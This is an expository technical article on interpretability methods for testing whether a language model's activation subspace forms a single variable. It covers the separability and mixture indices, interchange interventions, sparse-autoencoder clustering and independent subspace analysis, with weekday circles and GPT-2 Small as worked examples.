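# Statistical and causal tests of whether an activation subspace is one variable

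## What it means to treat several dimensions as one variable

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network's internal computations turn inputs into outputs. Much of the work is finding the network's variables, the quantities it computes along the way, such as the language of a text or the day of the week a sentence mentions. Unlike variables in source code, these aren't labeled. Researchers see only long lists of numbers and have to decide which combinations of them form one variable.

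A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a fixed-length list of numbers for each token, called the activation. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the list has 768 entries, so each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A subspace is a line, a plane, or a flat higher-dimensional equivalent that passes through the origin of that space. Its dimension is the number of independent directions in it. These directions need not line up with individual entries, and a single direction can involve all 768.

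A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) defines it as a function from some of the possible inputs to points in a space of one or more dimensions. The feature is active on those inputs. The paper's simplest example maps each whole-number token to its value. This feature is one-dimensional, and it is active on "12" but not on "cat".

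For years most researchers assumed that every feature was like this and took up one direction. The idea goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". It grew into the linear representation hypothesis. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states it as the claim that a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. Some versions also require that the model use the direction. In the discussion under the LessWrong essay *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the essay's author describes a feature as a direction that also has "a specific function in the model".

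The days of the week fit this picture badly. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, so the seven days can't be placed along a line with equal distances between consecutive days. They can be placed that way around a circle, which requires two dimensions.

### Two senses of "linear"

Engels and colleagues found such circles in language models, and the first version of their paper prompted a discussion of the word "linear" in its title. A circle of weekdays lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace, and the network can add the plane's contents to the rest of the activation just as it adds single directions. The weekday feature is "non-linear" only in the sense that its values do not lie along one line. In a footnote to the current version, Engels and colleagues credit the discussion with separating two claims that the linear representation hypothesis had combined: that every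 representation lies along a line, and that an activation is a sum of representations, only a few of which are present at a time. They dispute the first claim and keep the second.

Chris Olah of Anthropic, whose team had helped to popularise the hypothesis, made a similar correction in *Circuits Updates* (2024). He wrote that the team's earlier definition had confused one-dimensional features with features that are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thinks linearity matters far more. Most existing methods still work with little change if some features need several dimensions, but if features do not add, even how to read a network's weights becomes an open question again. Scaling also restricts the shapes a feature can take. Each point on the weekday circle lies on a ray from zero, and distance along that ray can represent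 how strongly "Tuesday" is present, so the angle has to represent which day it is.

A feature's dimension is the number of directions the feature needs. It can be confused with the width of the activation, which is set by the network's design and is the same for every feature in the network. The LessWrong post *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features* describes initially misreading "one-dimensional feature" in this way, as a reference to the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 Small activation.

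Olah points out that you can describe a circle as infinitely many one-dimensional features, one for each ray, with no ray privileged over the others. You can also use any two non-parallel directions in the plane as axes. Since a description in single directions is always available, researchers need some further ground for saying whether two dimensions make up one variable or two.

### Weekdays and map coordinates

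In an idealised weekday circle of radius 1, Monday is at the far right and the other days follow anticlockwise at equal intervals. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the horizontal axis, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. The vertical axis separates the days in each pair (for example, Tuesday is at 0.78 and Sunday at −0.78), but neither axis on its own measures a property of days that has a name.

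Earlier work found directions in language models from which a place's latitude and longitude can be read, and together these directions span a plane that resembles a map. Here each axis has a name. The two coordinates nearly always occur together, since any place that has a latitude has a longitude, but Engels and colleagues doubt that they belong to one feature.

There is a statistical reason to count two dimensions as two variables if, over many inputs, they take their values independently of each other or are active on different inputs. There is a causal reason if changing one dimension and leaving the other alone makes the network behave as though only one property of the input had changed.

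Independence is usually measured by mutual information, which is how much learning one thing narrows down another. Knowing that a playing card is a heart tells you that it is red, so suit and colour share information. It doesn't help you guess whether the card is a king, so suit and rank share none. On the weekday circle, a horizontal value of 0.62 leaves only two possible vertical values. Rotating the axes does not make the coordinates independent, because at most angles all seven days get different values on each axis, and one coordinate then determines the other. Latitude and longitude are much closer to independent, but knowing one can still narrow down the other. For example, a town at 45 degrees south must be in Chile, Argentina or New Zealand, which limits its possible longitudes.

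The basic tool for the causal question is the interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies part of its activation. The researcher then runs the network on a different input, the base, replaces the corresponding part with the copy, and lets the run finish. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes this as fixing a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. The intervention uses only such values because most of the numbers one could write into a network are ones that no input would ever produce there, as *RAVEL* (2024), a test suite for interpretability methods, makes explicit.

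Suppose the base input mentions Monday and the source mentions Thursday. Swapping the whole plane replaces Monday with Thursday. Swapping only the horizontal coordinate gives the point (−0.90, 0), which lies in the direction halfway between Thursday and Friday. Both coordinates came from real inputs, but together they don't correspond to any day. With Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, swapping only the longitude gives a real place near the Pacific coast of Russia. Latitude and longitude can therefore be treated as separate variables, though this doesn't show that a network treats them that way. Latitude alone is enough to tell which of two cities is further north, but naming a city's country requires both coordinates.

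Two sets of variables can carry the same information and still play different causal roles. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit that checks whether two inputs match, checks whether another two inputs match, and then reports whether those two answers agree. One description of the circuit uses both answers as its variables. Another uses the answer for one pair of inputs and the final verdict. The values in either description determine the values in the other, so the two carry exactly the same information, but changing a variable can have different effects in each. In the first description, flipping either answer flips the output. In the second, the output copies the verdict, so flipping the one remaining answer has no effect on it. They argue that the same system divides into different variables depending on which operations on it are allowed.

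The shape of a cloud of activations can also mislead, as it does for the weekday circle. Olah had suggested that if "midnight on Tuesday" fell between Tuesday and Wednesday, the plane would seem to hold one continuous quantity, which would favour counting it as a single multidimensional feature. Engels and colleagues reported that times early in the day shift the representation towards the day before, and late times towards the day after. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. They found the same shifts, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activation about as far. They also used prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday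 at around". Pushing the activation along the circle towards the next or previous day hardly changed the predicted hour. An equal push in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a ring. Continuity is therefore no longer a reason to treat the plane as a unit, at least in this model. The plane is still one variable, with seven values, because its horizontal and vertical coordinates have no meaning separately.

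### Splitting and lumping

There are two ways to get the count wrong. One can split a single variable into parts, or lump two variables together.

If the weekday circle is split into its two coordinates, a description of the network will list a "horizontal" and a "vertical" feature, neither of which has a clear meaning on its own. Changing only one coordinate can produce a point that corresponds to no day, and the network's behaviour at that point may be a poor guide to how it handles real days. A monitor that reads only the horizontal coordinate cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because both have the same horizontal value.

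Lumping several variables together is harder to notice because a swap that includes too much still produces the intended change. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (models that rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary), gives the example of editing a network so that it treats Paris as a city in Japan but still treats French as the language spoken there. The score therefore averages two measurements, whether the intended attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same. Copying the entire activation from Tokyo to Paris would score well on the first and badly on the second, because it would also change the language to Japanese. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark, includes this full swap as a baseline for the country, continent and language of cities. Half of its test prompts concern the attribute that the researchers meant to change, and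 half concern something else. The full swap fails this test completely, but the problem would have gone unnoticed if every prompt had concerned the intended attribute.

Lumping country and language into a single "facts about Paris" variable also obscures that the network can use the country without the language. A monitor built on that variable will raise an alarm when either one changes, but won't show which.

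Sometimes every method tried fails to separate two attributes. *RAVEL* treats this as possible evidence about how the network organises information. But a poor method would fail in the same way, so a failed separation is weaker evidence that the attributes are one variable than a clean separation is that they are two.

### Where the contrast comes from

Engels and colleagues themselves distinguished the statistical question from the causal one. Their main definition counts a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes divides it into parts that are independent or parts that are never active together. For use on real data, they relax both conditions into numerical scores. The definition depends only on how activations are distributed, not on what the network then does with them.

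In an appendix, they distinguish statistical reducibility from an alternative, computational reducibility, which depends on whether a representation can be split without changing how well the network performs a particular set of tasks. They call computational reducibility important but left it out of the main definition because it requires someone to choose the prompts, and they wanted a method that could find features without being told what to look for.

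Statistics can be gathered from ordinary text, whereas a causal test needs suitable prompts and a network that can answer them. Such prompts are easy to write for weekdays: 49 questions, each asking for the day that falls between one and seven days after a given day. But the search of a single layer of GPT-2 Small sorted the dictionary's directions into 1,000 groups, and for most of those nobody knows in advance what to ask. Even when the question is obvious, the network may be unable to answer it. GPT-2 has a clear weekday circle but gets only 8 of the 49 questions right, so there is almost no correct behaviour for an intervention to disturb. A causal result also applies only to what its prompts test. Prompts about which of two cities lies further north, for example, would leave the role of longitude untested.

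## Testing a subspace by the distribution of its activations

A statistical test of a subspace starts with a cloud of points, one for each input on which the candidate feature is active, placed at the feature's position on that input. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) use only the shape of this cloud to decide whether the feature breaks into smaller ones. Their paper, which covers weekday circles, is now titled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*.

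### Reducible and irreducible features

Suppose the feature f has d dimensions. We map each point f to Rf + c, where R is an orthonormal d × d matrix that rotates the points without stretching them, and c is a fixed vector that shifts them if necessary. The first k of the new coordinates form a, and the rest form b. When d = 2, a and b are single numbers, the positions along two perpendicular axes.

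The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation, shift and cut meets at least one of two conditions. It is separable if

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b),

where p is the probability of each position among the inputs on which the feature is active. This is the ordinary definition of independence, the relation between the suit and rank of a playing card.

The feature is a mixture if the cloud consists of two parts that do not overlap, one of them flat:

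p(a, b) = w p₁(a) δ(b) + (1 − w) p₂(a, b).

The number w, strictly between 0 and 1, is the share of points in the flat part. The Dirac delta δ(b) puts all of that part's probability at b = 0, so only a varies there. The remaining points follow p₂. (Engels and colleagues used the separate symbols p₁ and p₂ in their first version but write p for both in the current one.) Their example of a mixture is a "one-hot" encoding of dog breeds, in which each breed has its own direction and only one is active at a time. Any other feature is irreducible.

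In an appendix, Engels and colleagues say they want to identify representations of a single object or concept that needs several dimensions. The mixture clause checks that the dimensions are always used together, under any rotation of the axes. If many points in a plane lie on one line, the network is using only one dimension on those inputs, and the line probably belongs to a smaller feature.

The separability clause is for features that often occur together but describe different things. The mixture clause would not split latitude and longitude, for example, but Engels and colleagues treat them as separable because they regard the two values as independent. The latitudes and longitudes of real places are only approximately independent, so the equation does not hold exactly, and a researcher has to decide how much dependence to tolerate.

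### The two indices

Because real activations are also noisy and limited in number, Engels and colleagues score each condition by degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b),

where I(a; b) is the mutual information between the two parts and the minimum runs over all rotations and cuts. Mutual information is the sum, over all combinations of a and b, of p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]. It is one bit when learning one part settles a fifty-fifty question about the other. The shift c drops out, because moving the whole cloud doesn't change how much one coordinate reveals about the other. A low S means that the feature comes apart along some pair of axes.

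The ε-mixture index is

M_ε(f) = max P( |v · f + c| < ε √E[(v · f + c)²] ).

In this formula, v is a direction in the feature's space, v · f is the position of a point along that direction, and c is a single number. The points where v · f + c = 0 form a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. P is the share of active points that satisfy the inequality, and E is an average over active points, so the square root is their root-mean-square distance from the line. At ε = 0.1, the points that satisfy the inequality lie in a band that extends a tenth of that distance on either side of the line. Maximizing over all v and c finds the band that holds the most points.

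*Notes on Geometry Papers*, a set of online reading notes, gives the simple example of a two-dimensional feature that uses one axis on 60% of its active inputs and the other axis on 40%. A band along the first axis contains the 60%, so M is about 0.60. A good candidate for an irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

### Estimating them

In a plane, one angle fixes the rotation, so Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. They first subtract the mean from the points, divide by their root-mean-square length and multiply by √2, which gives the coordinates an average variance of 1. They then clip the points to a 6 by 6 square around the origin and divide the square into a 40 by 40 grid of cells, each 0.15 wide. The share of points in each cell estimates p(a, b), and the row and column totals estimate p(a) and p(b). They estimate S as the lowest mutual information among the 1,000 angles.

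For M they use gradient descent, which improves v and c in many small steps. Gradient descent can't use a plain count of the points inside the band, because moving the band slightly usually leaves the count unchanged. They therefore soften the edge with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so that points near the edge count partially. A "temperature" sets how soft the edge is, and they lower it steadily from 1 to 0 over 10,000 steps. They calculate the final value with a hard edge.

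Either search can miss the best answer. If the best angle is not among the 1,000 tested, S comes out too high, and if gradient descent settles on a band that is not the best one, M comes out too low. Both errors make a feature look more irreducible than it is.

Engels and colleagues tried the procedures on four artificial clouds of points. For feature a, the best band held 63.96% of the points, which they judged a likely mixture, and the minimum mutual information was about 0.37 bits, which they call medium. Feature b had 17.84% of its points in the band and a large minimum mutual information, so they judged it neither a mixture nor separable. Feature c had 7.94% in its band and a minimum below 0.5 bits, which makes it likely separable. Feature d had 25.90% in its band and also a minimum below 0.5 bits.

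The last result shows that the cut-offs are unsettled. Feature d is irreducible according to its heading, but likely to be both a mixture and separable according to the caption below. The figures for feature a also changed between versions, with Engels and colleagues originally reporting 36.21% in the band and at least 0.5 bits. The procedures give sensible results in the clear cases, but four clouds are too few to determine where "reducible" should begin.

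### Four shapes worked by hand

Some idealised clouds are simple enough to score without a computer, and they give a better feel for the numbers.

| Cloud | Separability index | Mixture index at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent fair bits, on a square | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| One of three values, on a triangle | 0.918 bits | 2/3 |
| Seven equally likely points on a circle | 1.95 bits | 2/7 (0.29) |
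| Continuous ring | no finite value | 0.22 |

A fair bit is a variable with two equally likely values. With one bit on the horizontal axis and another on the vertical, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The horizontal position gives no information about the vertical one, so S is 0. A line along one side of the square passes through two of the four corners, and no line passes through three, so M is 1/2.

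The triangle has three equally likely corners at equal distances. At most angles, each corner has a different value on each axis, so either coordinate identifies the corner, and the mutual information between the coordinates is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The mutual information is lowest when one side of the triangle is parallel to an axis. Two corners then share a value on the other axis, so that coordinate takes one value two thirds of the time and another one third of the time. Its entropy is (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ (3/2) = 0.918 bits. The coordinate along the side fully determines it, so the mutual information is also 0.918 bits. A line along that side contains two of the three corners.

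The seven points are the ideal weekday circle, with Monday at the far right. The vertical value identifies the day, while every day except Monday shares its horizontal value with one other day. The mutual information between the two values therefore equals the entropy of the horizontal value, which is (1/7) log₂ 7 + 3 × (2/7) log₂ (7/2) = 1.95 bits. For most other orientations of the circle, it is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. A line meets a circle in at most two places, and the band at ε = 0.1 is too narrow to include a third day, so M is 2/7.

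On a continuous ring where every angle is equally likely, the best band lies near the edge, where the ring runs almost parallel to it. For a ring of radius 1, the band's centre line is 0.887 from the centre of the ring. The ring's root-mean-square distance from that line is √(0.5 + 0.887²) = 1.134, and the band extends a tenth of that, 0.113, to either side, from 0.773 out to the ring's edge at 1. It covers an arc of about 79 degrees, a share of 0.22. The exact mutual information between the two coordinates is infinite, because one coordinate determines the other exactly, apart from its sign. Any finite estimate therefore reflects the width of the grid cells.

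Engels and colleagues say that a continuous representation would have a lower mixture index than one with gaps between the days, and the drop from 0.29 to 0.22 supports this. But the drop is small, so seven separate states, like those Gupta and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, look nearly as irreducible by this measure as an unbroken ring. Both figures are also close to the 25.90% that led to feature d being labeled "likely a mixture".

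### Discrete concepts

Read literally, the mixture clause seems to make every feature with a finite number of exact values reducible. For the seven weekdays, a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of the probability, and the other five sevenths lies off the line. The two parts do not overlap, so they satisfy the formula with w = 2/7. The same construction works for any finite set of exact points in two or more dimensions, so the weekday circle would count as reducible under the definition that Engels and colleagues built to describe it.

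Noise reverses the answer. If each day's activations are spread over a small area of the plane instead of falling on an exact point, the chance of one landing exactly on any given line is zero, so nothing is a mixture, including the dog breeds. The strict clause therefore can't distinguish between discrete concepts, and the researcher has to rely on the graded index and a chosen cut-off.

The graded index M can distinguish two concepts that each have seven exclusive values and carry the same amount of information, because it depends on how the values are arranged. Suppose there are seven equally common dog breeds, each at the same distance from all the others. This arrangement needs six dimensions, and a hyperplane can pass through any six of the seven breeds, so M is 6/7. Seven equally common weekdays on a circle score 2/7. Engels and colleagues count the breeds as a mixture because each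 breed can have its own direction, whereas the days share two directions. That may be a useful distinction, but "breed" is as much a single variable as "weekday" in the everyday sense, so the index doesn't separate one variable from several in that sense.

### Gaussian clouds

The paper's standard example of a separable feature is the normal, or Gaussian, distribution. A Gaussian in several dimensions can always be rotated so that its coordinates are uncorrelated, and uncorrelated coordinates that are jointly Gaussian are independent. S is therefore 0 for every Gaussian, however the network uses the plane. It would be 0 even if later layers used only the angle of each point, which depends on both coordinates.

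In a round Gaussian cloud, every pair of perpendicular axes gives independent coordinates, so the test shows that the plane splits but not along which axes. Statisticians know this problem from independent component analysis, a method for recovering independent sources from mixed data. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a set of lecture notes, explains that a set of independent Gaussian components can be transformed into a different independent set, so the method allows at most one Gaussian source. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) likewise shows that two Gaussian sources are enough to make the answer ambiguous. An elongated Gaussian does have a definite pair of axes under the rotations that Engels and colleagues allow, but these are just the directions in which the cloud is longest and shortest, and they need not correspond to quantities that the network uses.

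There is a practical reason to treat Gaussians this way. A plane that collects many small, unrelated influences tends to look Gaussian, and researchers would not want to report it as a discovery. The mixture index alone would not exclude it. At ε = 0.1, the best band runs through the middle of the cloud and holds only 8% of the points, which is a better score than the weekday circle gets. The separability index excludes such a plane, but it also excludes any real two-dimensional variable with the same shape.

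### Choices that change the result

Both indices describe a cloud of activations that depends partly on the researcher's choices, including the choice of text. Suppose a plane holds two bits, one for whether a passage is in French and one for whether it concerns law. In a collection where the bits are fair and independent, the separability index S is 0 bits and the mixture index M is 0.50. In another collection, where each bit is still fair but the two agree 80% of the time, S rises to 0.28 bits. M rises to 0.80, because a diagonal line through the two combinations where the bits agree now covers 80% of the points. The higher S is evidence against the plane being reducible and the higher M is evidence for it, even though the network hasn't changed.

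The score also depends on which inputs count as active. Suppose a weekday feature is active on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest. If the cloud included every token, 99% of the points would lie at zero, and any line through zero would give an M of at least 0.99. The definition avoids this by using only active inputs. In practice, Engels and colleagues work with groups of directions from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and ignore any input on which no direction in the group is active. A plane's score thus depends on the autoencoder as well as the network. *Notes on Geometry Papers* points out that this filter helps the weekday group look tidy, because the remaining inputs all relate to weekdays and are likely to differ mainly by day.

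The search is manageable in two dimensions, but in five dimensions a rotation has ten angles, and a grid with 40 divisions per axis has over 100 million cells. Engels and colleagues therefore find each group's principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its cloud varies most, in order. They score the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, then average the four scores. The weekday circle lies in components 2 and 3, because the first component mostly measures how strongly the feature is present. The average can be low even when one plane scores high. If a perfect weekday circle had a separability of 1.95 bits and the other three planes scored 0, the group would get 0.49 bits.

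A test that examines one plane at a time can also miss structure that involves three dimensions. An example is three bits, coded as +1 and −1, where the third is always the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so each plane that contains two of the axes shows the square from the table, with a separability of 0. Yet any two of the bits determine the third, so the mutual information between one bit and the other two together is one bit.

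The restriction to perpendicular axes can cause the opposite error, making two independent variables look hard to separate. If a network stores two independent fair bits along directions 60 degrees apart, the four points form a slanted diamond instead of a square. No rotation makes it a square, so the separability index is 1 bit instead of 0, higher than for the triangle. Engels and colleagues assume that separate features occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, and if so, this error should be rare.

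The last two choices are the band's width and the size of the grid cells. For the ideal weekday circle, a band with ε = 0.2 is wide enough to hold three neighbouring days, which raises M from 2/7 to 3/7. Cell size matters most for continuous shapes. On a ring, halving the cell width adds about one bit to the estimated mutual information, as long as there are enough points to fill the cells. With too few points, even independent coordinates look related. In the extreme case, 20 points that each fall in their own row and column give an estimate of 4.3 bits, whatever distribution they came from.

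An S of 0.4 or an M of 0.3 means little by itself because the scores depend on so many settings. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their scores give a "possibly subjective" degree of reducibility, and they compare the weekday plane with other groups of directions from the same layer of GPT-2. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most of those groups score below 0.2 on separability and above 0.4 on mixture. The evidence that the weekday plane is irreducible is that its separability is higher and its mixture index lower than is typical.

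## Searching a whole layer for groups of dimensions

The separability and mixture indices score a plane that someone has already chosen. A layer of GPT-2 Small contains infinitely many planes, so a researcher who doesn't know what to look for needs a way to pick candidates. Engels and colleagues get candidate planes from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) learn a rotation that divides the whole activation into subspaces at once, without an autoencoder.

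### Clustering the directions in a dictionary

The weights that a sparse autoencoder gives to its dictionary's directions are never negative, and most of them are zero. For an activation x, training minimises

‖x − D·a‖² + λ × (number of nonzero weights), where a = ReLU(E·x).

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, E is a learned matrix that produces the weights a, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and λ is the penalty for each active direction. In practice, researchers use a smoother penalty because the number of active directions does not change smoothly.

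The penalty, λ for each active direction, favours many directions spread around the plane of the weekday circle over a single pair of axes. If the dictionary had only two directions in that plane, most days would need both, for a penalty of 2λ, whereas with seven directions, one pointing at each day, every day would need only one. Engels and colleagues checked this on an artificial ring of points. An autoencoder with two directions used both for every point and needed a constant offset to centre the ring. With ten, the directions spread out around the ring, and only some were active for each point.

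The autoencoder thus splits a two-dimensional feature into several directions, which clustering has to regroup. The simplest method compares every pair of directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It links each pair above a threshold and treats every connected set as a cluster. If the directions for the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.62. A threshold of 0.5 would link each day to the next and so put all seven in one cluster, even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions.

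The researcher then runs the autoencoder on many activations, discards those for which none of the cluster's directions is active, and rebuilds each of the rest from those directions alone. They can then plot the rebuilt points or score them with the two indices.

Engels and colleagues tried the procedure on artificial data with two circles in perpendicular planes. Each point was equally likely to lie on either circle. An autoencoder with 64 directions placed nearly all of its active ones in one of the two planes, and clustering recovered both circles. However, they had told the clustering method to look for two groups, and nobody would know the number of groups in a real layer beforehand.

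For layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, they used a dictionary of about 25,000 directions. They divided it into 1,000 clusters, a number chosen in advance, using spectral clustering, which groups items by similarity. They looked at plots of roughly 500 clusters and picked out three circles, for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. They then ranked all 1,000 clusters by S × (1 − M), the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

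If the score were unrelated to the circles, the chance of all three landing in the top 28 would be about one in 50,000. But Engels and colleagues picked these clusters for their shape, which is also what the indices measure. The ranking therefore shows that the indices match human judgments of shape, but it doesn't show that the clusters near the top are the network's variables. Engels and colleagues are unsure whether they failed to interpret some of the other high-scoring clusters. The months' high rank also depends on how the two indices are combined. A second ranking, based on each cluster's position in two separate lists, puts the three circles 8th, 105th (the months) and 12th.

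For Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they needed a different clustering method because its dictionary has 65,536 directions. They linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a similarity below 0.5, which gave about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 directions each. They inspected around 2,000 and found the days and months again, with "winter" between December and January, but no other obviously interpretable and irreducible feature. The weekday cluster appeared only at intermediate similarity thresholds, because a low threshold put every direction into one cluster and a high one left each direction on its own. When Huang and Hahn later applied this linking method to GPT-2 Small, they usually got a few big clusters and many small ones.

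Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are, but not whether the network uses them on the same inputs. Engels and colleagues suggest also using Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs on which both directions are active divided by the number on which at least one is. They would link a pair if either measure were high. This could group parts of a feature that happen to be perpendicular. It would also tend to group latitude with longitude, and the separability index would then be needed to separate them.

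### Bringing neighbours closer together

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. These directions interfere when several features are active at once, but cause little trouble when only one is. Huang and Hahn therefore expect training to push features that can't occur together into a shared subspace, and features that often occur together into perpendicular ones. They expect groups of mutually exclusive features to be common. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token.

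The toy network compresses the values of 40 features into 12 numbers and then reconstructs them. The features form two groups of 20. On each input, each group has a 75% chance of containing one active feature, with a value between 0 and 1, and otherwise contains none. After training, every feature direction in one group was perpendicular to every feature direction in the other, and each group occupied five dimensions. The reconstruction left 5.9% of the variance in the original values unexplained.

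This separation depends on the groups often being active together. With these settings, both are active on 56% of inputs. When Huang and Hahn lowered each group's chance of being active to 25%, so that both were active on only 6% of inputs, the two groups' directions were no longer fully perpendicular. Many properties of text are rarer than that, so training puts less pressure on a real network to keep them in perpendicular subspaces.

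Their method, neighbour distance minimisation, looks for such subspaces using only the activations. It multiplies each activation by a square matrix R, which can rotate and reflect the space but not stretch it, and cuts the resulting list of numbers into blocks. Each block is one subspace. For every activation and every block, a search finds the other activation whose contents in that block are closest. Gradient descent then adjusts R to minimise

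(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾),

where N is the number of activations, ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the nth rotated activation, n* is its nearest neighbour in that block, and dist is the ordinary straight-line distance.

A three-dimensional example shows why this could work. Suppose one group has three feature directions in the horizontal plane, and the other has two on the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Seen from above, the activations lie along three lines, so each has a close neighbour. They fill the plane when seen from the side, because every horizontal position can occur with every height, so neighbours are further apart. Splitting the space into the horizontal plane and the vertical axis therefore gives shorter distances between neighbours than a split that mixes them.

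Huang and Hahn also connect the objective to total correlation, which extends mutual information to more than two variables:

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are, and X₁ to X_S are the contents of the S subspaces. Rotation doesn't change the last term, the entropy of the whole activation, so if shorter neighbour distances mean lower entropy within the subspaces, they also mean a lower C.

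For example, two independent fair bits form the corners of a square, with a joint entropy of 2 bits. When the axes are parallel to the square's sides, each coordinate has an entropy of 1 bit, so C is 0. At 45 degrees, each coordinate takes three values and has an entropy of 1.5 bits, so C is 1 bit. At any other angle, each coordinate has a different value at each corner and an entropy of 2 bits, so C is 2 bits. Minimising C therefore aligns the axes with the sides of the square.

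The link is only approximate, and Huang and Hahn call it heuristic. The standard entropy estimate uses the average logarithm of the neighbour distances, multiplied by the number of dimensions. Their objective uses the distances themselves, so a few isolated points can have more influence. It also gives large subspaces no extra weight. They report that adding the logarithm did not help in early trials.

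### Choosing the number of subspaces

Gradient descent can adjust the rotation R but not the number or size of the blocks. The procedure therefore starts with many small blocks of equal size and trains R for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between every pair of blocks and divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions. If the result is above a threshold, the procedure merges the two blocks, and later neighbour searches use the merged block. Training and merging continue until no pair exceeds the threshold or training reaches a set limit.

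In the toy network, Huang and Hahn began with six blocks of two dimensions. By the time merging started, each block depended on only one of the two groups of features. The method ended with two blocks of six dimensions, one for each group. Each group occupies only five dimensions, so each block includes a spare one. This happens because the method has to assign all 12 dimensions to blocks, and blocks built from pairs can't have five. A block's size is therefore an unreliable measure of a variable's dimension, even when the method has found the right variable.

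Training often got stuck with a block that mixed two groups. The fix was to repeatedly pick two blocks that had long neighbour distances and shared information, and mix them with a random rotation. With four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, the procedure again found the right number of subspaces. Merging was easy in this case because blocks from the same group had mutual information of about 0.5 per dimension, against less than 0.03 for all other pairs. Toy networks with 160 and 400 features gave results close to the true groups but not perfect. These experiments show that the method can usually find exclusive groups when a network has them, but they are not evidence that language models have such groups.

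For GPT-2 Small, the starting blocks had 32 dimensions, and each search for a neighbour covered about 410,000 activations. For activations after the fifth of the model's 12 layers, the procedure produced 11 subspaces of 32 to 128 dimensions. To interpret them, Huang and Hahn collected inputs whose activations pointed in nearly the same direction within a subspace. One subspace held the previous token, another the position in the text and another the general topic. Five held slightly different information about the last few tokens, and one mostly recorded whether a token was a repetition. They could not interpret the other two.

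This search could not isolate a two-dimensional weekday circle as a separate subspace, because every block had to have at least 32 dimensions. Engels and colleagues score only planes, so they would not recognise a 64-dimensional "previous token" variable as a unit. Each search of GPT-2 is therefore only a weak check on the other.

The number of subspaces also depends on the settings. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and got between 5 and 19 subspaces in a layer. They chose the combination whose subspaces did best in a set of intervention tests, so their final division of GPT-2 is not purely statistical.

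### Independent subspace analysis

Signal-processing researchers had already worked on dividing data into independent groups of dimensions. Independent subspace analysis extends independent component analysis, whose components are single directions, by allowing some components to have several dimensions. In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, Theis credits Jean-François Cardoso with the first version and removes the need to fix component sizes in advance.

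Theis calls a component irreducible if it contains no smaller independent component. This resembles the separability half of the definition used by Engels and colleagues, with no equivalent of the mixture half. He then looks for an invertible matrix W that turns the data X into independent, irreducible parts:

WX = (S₁, …, S_k).

If the data have finite covariance, such a division always exists and is unique, except that the order of equally large parts and the choice of axes within each part are arbitrary. Gaussian parts have to go into a single block because their axes are ambiguous. Gutch and Theis (2012) prove uniqueness under this condition in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*.

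This result fixes the sizes of the subspaces as well as their positions, but it applies only to exact independence. If no part of an activation is exactly independent of the rest, the unique answer is a single subspace with all 768 dimensions. To get a more useful division, a researcher has to accept parts that are only nearly independent, and Theis warns that such a division need not be unique and can depend on the algorithm. He ran three standard algorithms for one-dimensional components on data made from a two-dimensional part and a one-dimensional part. None of them recovered the original axes in 100 runs, although two did separate the two parts.

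The theorem also assumes that the dimensions of the parts add up to no more than the dimension of the space. A thousand separate planes would need 2,000 dimensions, far more than GPT-2 Small has. Engels and colleagues assume that a layer holds many more features than dimensions, in subspaces that are only roughly perpendicular, and their clusters can overlap. Huang and Hahn's subspaces cannot overlap, so their method has the same limit as independent subspace analysis.

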